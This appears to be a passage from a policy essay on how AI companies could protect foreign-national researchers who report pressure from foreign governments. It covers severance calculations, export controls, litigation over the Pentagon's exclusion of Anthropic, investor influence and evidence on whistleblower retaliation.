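L, Dana's loss if the company punished her, was $1 million in the earlier example. We can build that figure from its parts, again with invented numbers. Dana earns $300,000 a year and has $1.2 million of stock that would vest over the next three years. If she finds another US job within two months and the new employer replaces half her stock, she loses $50,000 in salary and $600,000 in stock, or $650,000 in total.

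A visa holder who has to leave the country might earn $150,000 less a year for two years, lose all the stock, worth $1.2 million, and value the disruption of moving at $200,000. That comes to $1.7 million. A citizen who needed six months to find a similar job would lose $750,000.

If Dana and the citizen each have a 60 percent chance of finding a job within two months, the citizen's expected loss is $690,000 and Dana's is $1.07 million, close to the earlier figure. If the grace period disappeared, Dana's chance of finding a sponsor in time might fall to 20 percent. Three months' notice might raise it to 80 percent.

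| Case (invented figures) | Chance of a new US job in time | L | L after $700,000 severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | No deadline | $690,000 | Nothing |
| Dana, current rules | 60% | $1,070,000 | $370,000 |
| Dana, no grace period | 20% | $1,490,000 | $790,000 |
| Dana, no grace period, three months' notice | 80% | $860,000 | $160,000 |

Severance that fully covers the citizen's loss falls well short of covering Dana's. Notice helps her more than extra severance does. Three months' notice would cost the company $175,000 in pay and vesting, but if there were no grace period, it would cut her expected loss by $630,000. The same amount in extra severance would cut it by only $175,000.

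The table leaves out her family, and any figure for that would be arbitrary. If Dana went home, the officials could question her directly, take her phone or stop her from leaving again. Suppose she would need $20 million to accept that risk. A 40 percent chance of having to go home would then add $8 million to L. Even with the severance, she would report only if she thought the chance of punishment was about half a percent or less.

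Most of the danger to her father isn't part of what she loses if the promise fails, because the officials know where he lives whether or not she reports. Good advice from the security team might make him safer, which would be a reason to report. Dismissal adds the risk that she would have to return to the country where he lives.

Severance pay can't remove that danger, but the company can help Dana move to another country. If it has an office in London, it could promise her a job there and help her apply for a British visa while she still has her American one. The British government would still decide whether to grant the visa, but she could know the answer before she reported the pressure.

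## Can governments, investors or new owners undo the promise?

The US government decides whether Dana can stay in the country, and it may also be her employer's customer and regulator. Foreign governments may own shares in the company. Any of these governments could give the company a new reason to break its promise, and a regulator could force the company to cut off her access.

### The Pentagon's complaint about foreign staff

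The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has already objected in court to an AI company's foreign staff. In early 2026 it was in a contract dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress created that label to keep out suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued.

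Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, defended the decision in a declaration dated 17 March. Particle News' *Anthropic rebuts Pentagon in new filings*, a short digest of the court papers, reports that the Pentagon cited Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, including workers from China, as a risk. Anthropic replied by pointing to its cleared personnel. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this reply some support. According to the order, the Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects.

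The Pentagon's worry has some basis. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and security clearances for the people who handle classified projects don't cover the many others who train the model. But Just Security notes that OpenAI and other developers have also recruited heavily from abroad, so the argument applied about as well to suppliers the Pentagon was willing to keep. Michael also made the argument two weeks after the department had decided.

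On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and that its stated security reasons appeared to be a pretext. She did not rely on the claim about foreign staff.

A second court then sided with the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Anthropic under another statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute defines a supply chain risk more broadly, so the supplier doesn't need hostile intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges pointed to an agency whose researchers could not get Claude to answer some questions,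 and to Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation.

Anthropic has asked the full court to hear the case again. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings before. Neither decision appears to settle whether foreign staff can make a supplier a security risk, so an agency could raise the argument again.

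### Keeping a known target on staff

Dana's company would read that filing with its own contracts in mind. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In the earlier model, a customer worth $50 million was enough to make a company break its promise.

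Michael was complaining about a category of employee, and the Pentagon's declaration apparently contained nothing as specific as Dana's report. Once she reports, her company has a dated record that a foreign government has found one particular researcher and wants to know who her manager is. An agency in a dispute with the company could ask whether anyone had approached the company's staff, and a lawsuit could force the company to hand over the record. If the company had dismissed Dana, it could say it had dealt with the problem.

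A better answer would be that the company's staff report approaches and that it knows how to handle them. A fair-minded security official would probably find that reassuring. The government's security clearance guidelines, SEAD-4, treat it as a concern if an employee has a foreign relative who could be used to pressure her, but count it in her favour if she promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as her agency required. An agency looking for a reason to drop the company would be harder to reassure.

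Some companies might prefer not to know about foreign pressure on their staff. They could discourage reports without punishing anyone, by answering the hotline slowly or sending every reporter the same form letter. A no-fault promise doesn't forbid this, and Dana would have no claim against a company that lost interest in reports.

The company also can't promise secrecy to everyone. Under federal rules, a company with a facility clearance must tell the government about contacts that suggest a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee. Dana is a foreign national and wouldn't normally hold a clearance, so the rule probably doesn't cover her. A cleared colleague whose father lives in the same city can expect her report to reach the Pentagon.

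Moving Dana off government work would satisfy some demands. Agencies can often require a contractor to take a particular person off their contract, which is much less than requiring it to dismiss her. Anthropic already had separate Claude models for national security customers. But the D.C. Circuit accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could be a risk, and a customer who shares that view may object to Dana working on any model.

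Dana's contract could require the company to resist a customer's demand before acting on it, by asking for the demand in writing and offering to keep her away from that customer's work. It could also borrow a rule from the statute that Hegseth used in the California case. Before excluding a supplier, he had to decide in writing that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. Lin found that he had repeated the statute's wording without discussing any alternative. So the contract should require the company to name each alternative to dismissal and say why it would not work. These reasons, written before the decision, would also be useful evidence for Dana if the company later changed its explanation, as the Pentagon did in the week between Michael's first and second declarations.

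### The Commerce Department's letter

A regulator can give a company orders, while a customer can only threaten to leave. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, wrote to Anthropic about two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Just Security, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to another country or releasing it to any foreign person, including those in the United States. The company couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

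For those 18 days, an employee in Dana's position would have been shut out along with colleagues who had never had a worrying call from home. Even a perfectly drafted no-fault promise would not have applied, because nobody was punishing her for a report. But she would have lost the same access she fears losing if she reports.

Under the deemed export rule, the government could apply export controls to staff working in San Francisco. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Letting Dana read a controlled file is legally much like emailing it to her home country. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under this rule, so a colleague with a green card could have gone on working.

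Most of Dana's work probably involves nothing controlled. But Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology even when the model itself does not. Suppose her team tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a nerve agent. If the model gives a good answer, the person running the test may have received information that the law forbids the company to give her. Aerospace and chip companies have handled similar problems for decades by restricting who can see certain files.

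The June letter applied only to those two models, but the department could send another. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US developers from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. A June executive order omitted the proposal after the industry objected.

The next big export rule for AI, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in November 2026, covers data centres that give companies in restricted countries remote access to advanced American chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the need for a licence depends on where the customer company has its headquarters and how much computing power it receives. Employing a Chinese researcher at an American company does not trigger the licence requirement. It therefore appears that,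 as in July, a single letter could end the access of foreign staff at the US developers.

### Help with vetting

A week before the June letter, the White House had taken a friendlier approach. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by helping to vet staff.

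Just Security proposes that the companies combine this help with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what terms. Most employees would need only a basic check. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw model weights would need something closer to a security clearance. This would be much better for Dana than a ban based on nationality.

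It would also ask her about the things she might report. The US rules on military technology, known as ITAR, already allow some companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing contact with their officials. If officials visited her father once, that would not be a continuing contact of hers, but a second visit, with messages in between that he passed on to her, would begin to look like one.

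A company that adopts such questions should decide beforehand how an honest answer affects the employee. If it uses SEAD-4's list of concerns, it should also give credit for prompt reporting, as SEAD-4 does. Otherwise, Dana would do better in her vetting interview if she had told nobody.

California law gives an employee some protection when her company hires an outside firm to investigate her. The company must tell her the nature and scope of the inquiry, get her written permission, and let her ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

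If federal agencies did the vetting, they could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. That would solve the problem Lyons describes but create a serious one for Dana. Her company might receive a single line advising it to limit her access, with no reasons that she or even the company could check. It might treat that line as an order, although a recommendation is not binding and probably would not bring the company within the national-security exception to discrimination law. Her contract could allow the company to act on unexplained advice only through a protective measure, with the usual time limit, pay and outside review.

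### Who bears the cost of an order

No private contract overrides a lawful order to cut Dana's access. Under general contract law, a government order can excuse a party from doing what the order prevents, unless the contract puts that risk on the party. The parties can therefore agree in the contract who pays while the order lasts.

Without such a term, the company could argue that an order ended its obligations to Dana. The H-1B wage rule would protect only her salary, and only while the company employed her. Under the narrow exception for legal orders described earlier, the company would keep paying her in full and restore her access when the order ended. In the earlier invented example, Dana earns about $2,000 a day including stock, so an 18-day ban like the one in June would cost the company roughly $35,000 for her. That is a small amount for a company that large, even if it paid the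 same for several hundred people.

A long order is harder to deal with. Suppose the department required a separate licence for each foreign researcher. Each application covers one person, as Just Security explains, and the company must keep her away from the controlled work until officials decide. Six months of waiting would cost $350,000 in pay and vesting, and the company could reasonably refuse to keep paying that indefinitely. It might promise full pay for a year, followed by severance, and agree to apply for the licence within two weeks of the order. Without that deadline, the company could force her out by never applying.

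Dana's chances of a licence would also depend on her nationality. Some exceptions allow companies to release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For military technology under ITAR, the official policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

Her report could count against her in licensing, and the company can't prevent that. Officials assess each applicant for the risk that the technology will end up somewhere else. If they ask whether any foreign government has approached her, the company can't lie, and its no-fault promise doesn't affect how they read her report. The company could still show her the application before submitting it and include an account of how quickly she came forward.

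### Shares held by foreign states

Several governments already have a financial interest in the companies that employ people like Dana, through investment funds that they own or control.

| Company | State-linked investors include |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, MGX (Abu Dhabi) |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX (Abu Dhabi), Humain (Saudi Arabia) |

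Some of these funds are close to the security services. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. But no fund is publicly known to have asked any of these companies to dismiss, move or identify an employee. The funds hold minority stakes, and US rules discourage them from seeking more control. A committee of federal agencies can review a foreign investment in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions.

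Insiders have described a softer kind of influence. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf investors. He worried that the prospect of further investment would give those investors some soft power and make their later requests harder to refuse, but he thought the company should hold firm if they asked for anything. The message is good evidence that he saw the danger, though not that anyone has given way.

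Suppose the officials who visited Dana's father work for a government whose fund owns 3 percent of her company. The fund may never mention her, but the company might still anticipate its objections. If the company had to replace the fund's money in the next round, it might get worse terms and lose $200 million. If it believed that keeping Dana made this 5 percentage points more likely, its expected loss from keeping her would rise by $10 million, which is more than the total expected cost of breaking the promise in the strongest version of the earlier model.

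The officials might not want her dismissed, though. If they hope to get information from her, she is useful to them only while she works there. They would be much more interested in whether she had told anyone. A director or investor who received a summary of recent security incidents could inadvertently reveal that she had, and the officials would then know that her father had passed on their questions. A state that wanted to punish a critic might well want her to lose her job, but it would first have to know what the company knew.

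The more important protection against an investor is control of information. The company could promise that no shareholder, board observer or director nominated by an investor will see the name or country of an employee who reports pressure, or the date of the report. When a report concerns a shareholder's own government, an outside lawyer could handle it and tell the board only that it exists. This would be awkward at a company whose executives were negotiating with that government. In the Alfozan case, prosecutors allege that OpenAI was meeting the Saudi communications ministry while the minister was in contact with one of its engineers. If so, a Saudi employee who wanted to report the ministry would have been reporting an organization that OpenAI was meeting on business.

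When Saudi officials recruited Twitter employees in the mid-2010s, a Saudi prince's company was one of Twitter's largest shareholders, but nobody has shown a connection between the two. The criminal case against Ahmad Abouammo concerned gifts and payments to an employee, not pressure through the shares. A state that can recruit employees directly may have little need to influence the company through its board.

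The chief executive can be the problem too. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang stepped down in November as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia after revelations of a romantic relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of being a Chinese operative. NPR had not independently verified the claims, and said it was not known whether she had influenced his lobbying for looser limits on chip sales to China. Whether or not the claims are true, employees who had reported pressure from the same state might not want their chief executive to see their reports. Dana's contract should let her report to an independent director without going through management.

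### When the company changes hands

A promise in a contract binds the company, so it still applies under a new chief executive. The effect of a sale depends on the kind of deal. If the buyer acquires the shares, Dana's employer stays the same and her contract continues. In a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the other company's contracts. But a buyer that acquires only the assets, such as the models and the computers, can usually choose which contracts to take, and it might not take Dana's.

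AI companies have also used a fourth method. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid for a licence to its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, hiring its founders and some of its researchers. Both start-ups survived, along with any promises they had made, but their former employees were working for someone else under new contracts. If Dana's team moved this way a month after she reported, the no-fault promise made to her would bind a company that no longer employed her.

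Executives' contracts often include a successor clause, which requires the company to make any buyer accept the contract in writing and lets the executive claim severance if it doesn't. Dana's clause should cover mass hiring by another company as well as a sale. It could say that the company will not sign a deal to transfer her team unless the new employer offers her the same protection, including for reports she has already made. A buyer willing to pay billions of dollars for the researchers would be very unlikely to abandon the deal over this term.

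Names can also leak during the sale. Buyers usually ask for a list of security incidents and possible legal claims before they commit. The company can give them totals and keep the files with its outside lawyer until the deal closes. If the buyer has foreign backers, Dana's file should stay with the lawyer after that, until Dana has agreed to who will see it.

xAI's combination with SpaceX in February 2026 raises a different problem, because the new parent builds rockets. ITAR covers much rocket technology, and SpaceX generally hires only citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum for jobs that involve it. The merger did not make xAI's language models into military technology, and neither company is publicly known to have applied SpaceX's hiring rules to xAI's researchers. The legal position of a visa holder who trains models there seems to be the same as before. It could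 change in practice if the companies merged their networks, because a visa holder who could open rocket designs would create an export problem. The company would then have to restrict either the files or the person, and restricting the person might be easier.

The Department of Justice sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had also applied these rules too widely by refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025 without a ruling on the claim. Since a cautious company may restrict more people than the law requires, Dana's contract should make her employer show her the rule it is relying on.

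A stock-market listing, such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026, leaves the employer and its contracts in place but changes who can become an owner. A foreign state's fund could buy shares through a broker without negotiating with the company. It would have to disclose a stake above 5 percent, but a smaller one might appear only in a quarterly list, if at all. However, a listed company depends less on any one investor for funding, so a fund that disliked a personnel decision would have less leverage over it.

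### Trustees and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies above management that are meant to consider more than profit. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Either body could hold management to a promise to staff by replacing directors who let management break it.

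Anthropic's trustees are badly placed to enforce the promise for one employee. They have no public role in personnel disputes, would not hear about Dana unless somebody told them, and cannot be made to act by her. Removing a director over the treatment of one researcher would be an extreme step. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's terms without its consent, so the body guarding the promise could lose its power. At OpenAI, many of the same people sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company when it adopted its present structure in October 2025, and a director is unlikely to judge harshly a decision he has just approved.

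OpenAI's history also suggests how much such power depends on support from others. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not keep him out. Colleagues who didn't know why Dana had left could not apply that kind of pressure.

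Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The directors may therefore take Dana's interests into account, but the law gives her no claim as an employee if they get the balance wrong. Only shareholders can sue over that, and under Delaware law they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A handful of researchers with vested stock could reach the $2 million threshold together, but they would still probably lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

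A body like the Trust could do more if the company gave it a small, definite job. The company could agree to notify the trustees within five days whenever it planned adverse action against someone who had reported foreign pressure, and to wait 30 days before acting. The trustees could ask for the file, hear from Dana if she wished, and give the board their opinion, without needing a veto. Managers might take more care over their reasons if they knew that people with power over the board would read them, and the trustees could learn of a planned breach in time to prevent it. The company should write the arrangement into both Dana's contract and the Trust's rules, so that neither shareholders nor a new chief executive could remove it without her agreement.

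## Do promises of protection get people to report?

Even if a company makes a binding no-fault promise, staff may not report because they may not believe it. Research on what makes employees speak up has almost always studied people who saw misconduct at work, such as fraud or harassment. There seems to be no published experiment on people approached by a foreign state, so the best available evidence comes from people whose situations only partly resemble Dana's.

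### A promise that may frighten its readers

In 2016 two accounting professors, James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, published an experiment suggesting that a promise not to retaliate can discourage reports. According to the American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests*, the participants were 68 graduate auditing students who averaged about a year's experience as auditors. They read a story about an accountant who finds that the partner in charge of a project has broken the rules on professional independence. The accountant's firm has an anonymous hotline. Half the students read a plain description of it, while the other half also read that nobody who used it would suffer retaliation, with examples including harassment and "loss of job or promotion".

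Students who read only the plain description rated the accountant's likelihood of reporting at 5.97 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). Those who also read the promise gave an average of 5.09. Wainberg and Perreault think the list made punishment easier to imagine. The association reports that the promise also raised the perceived risk to the accountant's career by about 25 percent, but it gives the higher average risk rating for the students who had not read the promise. It has probably swapped the two figures.

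No student had a job to lose by answering, and the gap is less than one point on a nine-point scale. Dana has already thought about being fired and having to leave the country, so a list of punishments would tell her little. The list might do more harm to a colleague who had received an odd message from a recruiter and had not yet thought of reporting it as risky. The experiment also tested words alone, so it doesn't show how people respond to a promise backed by severance or an outside review.

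Wainberg and Perreault would still have companies forbid retaliation, but describe each kind less vividly. A company could tell staff what will happen after a report: "You keep your salary, your stock goes on vesting, and an outside lawyer reviews any restriction." The list of forbidden acts can stay in the contract, where a court might need it.

### What happens when somebody contacts a hotline

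Employees may also doubt that anyone will deal with their report. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested this by sending nearly 250 firms four inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asking what he should do. At a fifth of the firms he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. But more than 90 percent of firms replied in good time. A journal published the study in 2020 as *Paper Versus Practice*.

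These were real companies answering what looked like real inquiries, so the results apply to Dana's company better than the students' answers do. But they don't show whether firms retaliate, because no employee had made the reports, so the firms had nobody to punish.

Dana's company could use the same method on itself. An outsider could write to the hotline claiming that officials had visited a relative, ask whether a suspended employee keeps her pay, and compare the reply with the policy. This would cost little and would show if the hotline's staff had never heard of the no-fault promise.

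More than 90 percent of the firms that Soltes contacted had outsourced their hotlines. He points out that this goes against the 1999 advice of Treviño and colleagues, who found that companies do better to keep reporting and investigation in-house. Laboratory experiments comparing in-house and outsourced hotlines have had conflicting results, and they also mostly ask people to imagine a case. Dana would probably care more about who reads the report than about who answers the phone.

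Anonymity can also reduce how much a company spends on investigating a report. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts, judged an allegation against senior executives and decided how much to spend on investigating it. According to strategy+business, a management magazine, they set aside about $24,000 when the report was anonymous and $40,000 when it was not. The money was imaginary, but the participants make this kind of decision at work. An anonymous report is harder to check, which may explain much of the gap. The magazine also notes that committee members who investigate energetically could put their own jobs at risk.

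### How often do reporters suffer for it?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and covering 15 industries. Seventeen of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the record is unclear for three more. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half, and four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had weighed against reporting in more than 40 percent of cases.

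Those rates are almost certainly too high for ordinary reports, as Beri and Baker partly acknowledge. Their sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in getting information out, and cases where a manager thanked the employee and fixed the problem rarely become well known. Nearly all of the 30 were also exposing their own organisation, and Dana is not doing that.

The order in which people reported may carry over better. Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80 percent made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker note that other studies of whistleblowers have found the same shift. So if a company handles Dana's first report badly, it may not hear about the second visit, though the FBI or a journalist might.

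### Fear among Chinese-born scientists

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from people who feared the US government, not their employer. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of academics under it, often over undisclosed ties to China. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues studied its effect on scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, partly through a survey with 1,304 replies. Of those who answered, 72 percent said they felt unsafe and more than a third said they felt unwelcome.

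A Stanford SCCEI brief on the same study reports that 61 percent of survey respondents had considered leaving the country and 45 percent were avoiding applying for federal grants. It also reports that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. The survey percentages may be too high because frightened people were probably more likely to respond. The departure figure doesn't have that problem because it comes from records of where scientists published.

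The grant figure is the most worrying one for a company that relies on voluntary reports. Applicants for federal grants have to disclose foreign ties, and a mistake on the form can later look like a lie. They can avoid that risk by not applying, and Dana can avoid a similar one by never telling the security team about her father's visitors.

Fear can also spread beyond the people under investigation. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, into scientists with links to China. It includes interviews with 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Two had lost their funding for several years, but most of the 12 were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Twelve interviews are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that one clumsy investigation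 at an AI company could keep staff who weren't investigated from reporting.

Most of these scientists worked at universities, and AI researchers in industry may behave differently. Thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving the US, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that most leading Chinese-origin AI researchers already in the country have stayed, though fewer may now be coming.

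Chinese researchers who stay in the US don't necessarily trust their employers. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes researchers who are wary of travelling abroad in case US officials refuse to let them back in. It also reports that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in part because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. An executive can have good reasons to say this, but a Chinese researcher who hears it may wonder how that executive would react to a report about her family, and a promise of protection in the handbook probably won't reassure her.

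### What AI company staff have said

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Computer Weekly reported that they wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Four of the five signatories who still worked at the companies signed anonymously, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The fifth, Neel Nanda, signed openly and still leads a research team at Google DeepMind.

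A few months earlier, a consultancy called Gladstone AI had interviewed more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading developers, for a report commissioned by the State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of that report as saying that many of those with concerns expected to lose influence over future decisions if they went public. Dana faces a milder version of this loss when her old team starts the next model without her.

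AIWI also interviewed insiders and reports in *AI Companies* that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One said in AIWI's survey that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said that managers automatically learn when someone takes the whistleblowing training. A company could quickly fix that by assigning the training to everyone.

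AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and people with complaints are probably more willing to talk to it, so these remarks show what some staff fear but not how common those fears are. A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University might help. They have been asking staff at six leading developers what stops them from speaking up, but were still collecting answers in June 2026.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

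Employees can also judge a company by how it has treated people who left. From about 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that permanently forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing stock that had already vested.

OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Few people outside the company knew this until Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published the story on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel anybody's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff that it had never done so, dropped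 the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement, and said it would release people from earlier bans unless they were mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

If OpenAI never cancelled any equity, the threat alone worked. A LessWrong post that AIWI cites estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Those who signed could not warn people who left later, so the practice did almost no damage to OpenAI's reputation for about seven years.

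OpenAI reversed its position within a day of the story becoming public, which is good evidence that the company cares what researchers think of it. An optimist could expect a similar reversal if Dana's dismissal became news. But the OpenAI story came out only because one person was prepared to risk most of what his family owned, and Dana might have to take a similar risk while officials in her home country could still find her father.

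OpenAI has since published the policy on raising concerns discussed earlier, and it would be unfair to assume it would act the same way now. The episode still gives employees a practical reason to ask for the exit paperwork before they report anything.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the same month that Kokotajlo resigned. Aschenbrenner's case, like Dana's, involved foreign espionage, but he was reporting weak security at the company, not that someone had approached him. EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Whistleblower Protections* quotes his warning that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient".

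Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that foreign states could steal OpenAI's secrets, and that management was displeased when he shared it with board members after a security incident. OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent a planning document to outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned. An OpenAI spokesperson said in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

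Nobody outside the company can determine which account is right, and no court has examined the case. Both accounts could be partly true. Many employers would punish an employee for sharing an internal document with outsiders, but a manager already annoyed by the memo might have been less willing to overlook it.

Aschenbrenner's former colleagues knew that he had warned about foreign spies and then lost his job. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that sequence could discourage other researchers from reporting. OpenAI could deny his version, but it could hardly prove its own without publishing details from his personnel file.

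### The record since 2024

The Future of Life Institute found no new public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic between the summer and November of 2025. This is mildly reassuring at best, since a quiet dismissal would not appear in the press.

Disputes elsewhere have mostly concerned subjects other than foreign pressure. William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, sued in November 2025, alleging that his supervisor had marginalised and blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches an order not to disparage Meta, according to a British member of parliament. Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily.

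No public case involves an employee who told an AI company about foreign pressure, so outsiders have no example of good treatment or bad.

AIWI rated six AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) and found that none publishes the outcomes of its whistleblowing reports. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 percent publish statistics on whistleblowing. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

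### How little five good outcomes prove

Suppose a company announces that five employees have reported foreign pressure and that it has punished none of them. This is weak evidence that reporting is safe, because a company with a 20% chance of punishing each reporter would have the same record about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Statisticians often ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record became very unlikely, usually meaning a chance of 5 percent. If the company punishes a share p of reporters, the chance that n reporters all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

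p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five reports, p is about 45 percent, so a company that punished almost half its reporters would have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing Dana this record.

| Reports, with nobody punished | Upper 95% bound on the punishment rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |

In the earlier example, Dana would report only if she put the chance of punishment below 5 percent, or below about 17 percent if she had $700,000 of severance. If she wanted the upper bound on that chance to be below her limit, she would need to see 59 unpunished reports, or 17 with the severance. If she also feared having to go home, her limit would fall to half a percent and she would need to see about 600.

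She could instead start by treating every rate of punishment as equally likely. Five cases without punishment would then lower her estimate to one in seven, or about 14 percent, and she would report with the severance but not without it. Contractual severance can therefore lead someone to report even when the company has only a short record of not punishing people.

The calculation also assumes that the five cases were like Dana's. The people who report first are probably those with the least to lose, such as permanent residents or researchers the company could not replace. If no customer demanded that the company remove any of the five, their treatment is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand to remove Dana. A company's own totals may therefore understate her risk, just as a list of famous whistleblowers overstates it.

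### Publishing a record without exposing anyone

OpenAI already publishes counts of government requests for user data. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account information other than content and 146 for content in the first half of 2026. Numbers that large don't identify anyone, but a count of foreign-pressure reports might be as low as four, which could reveal who reported.

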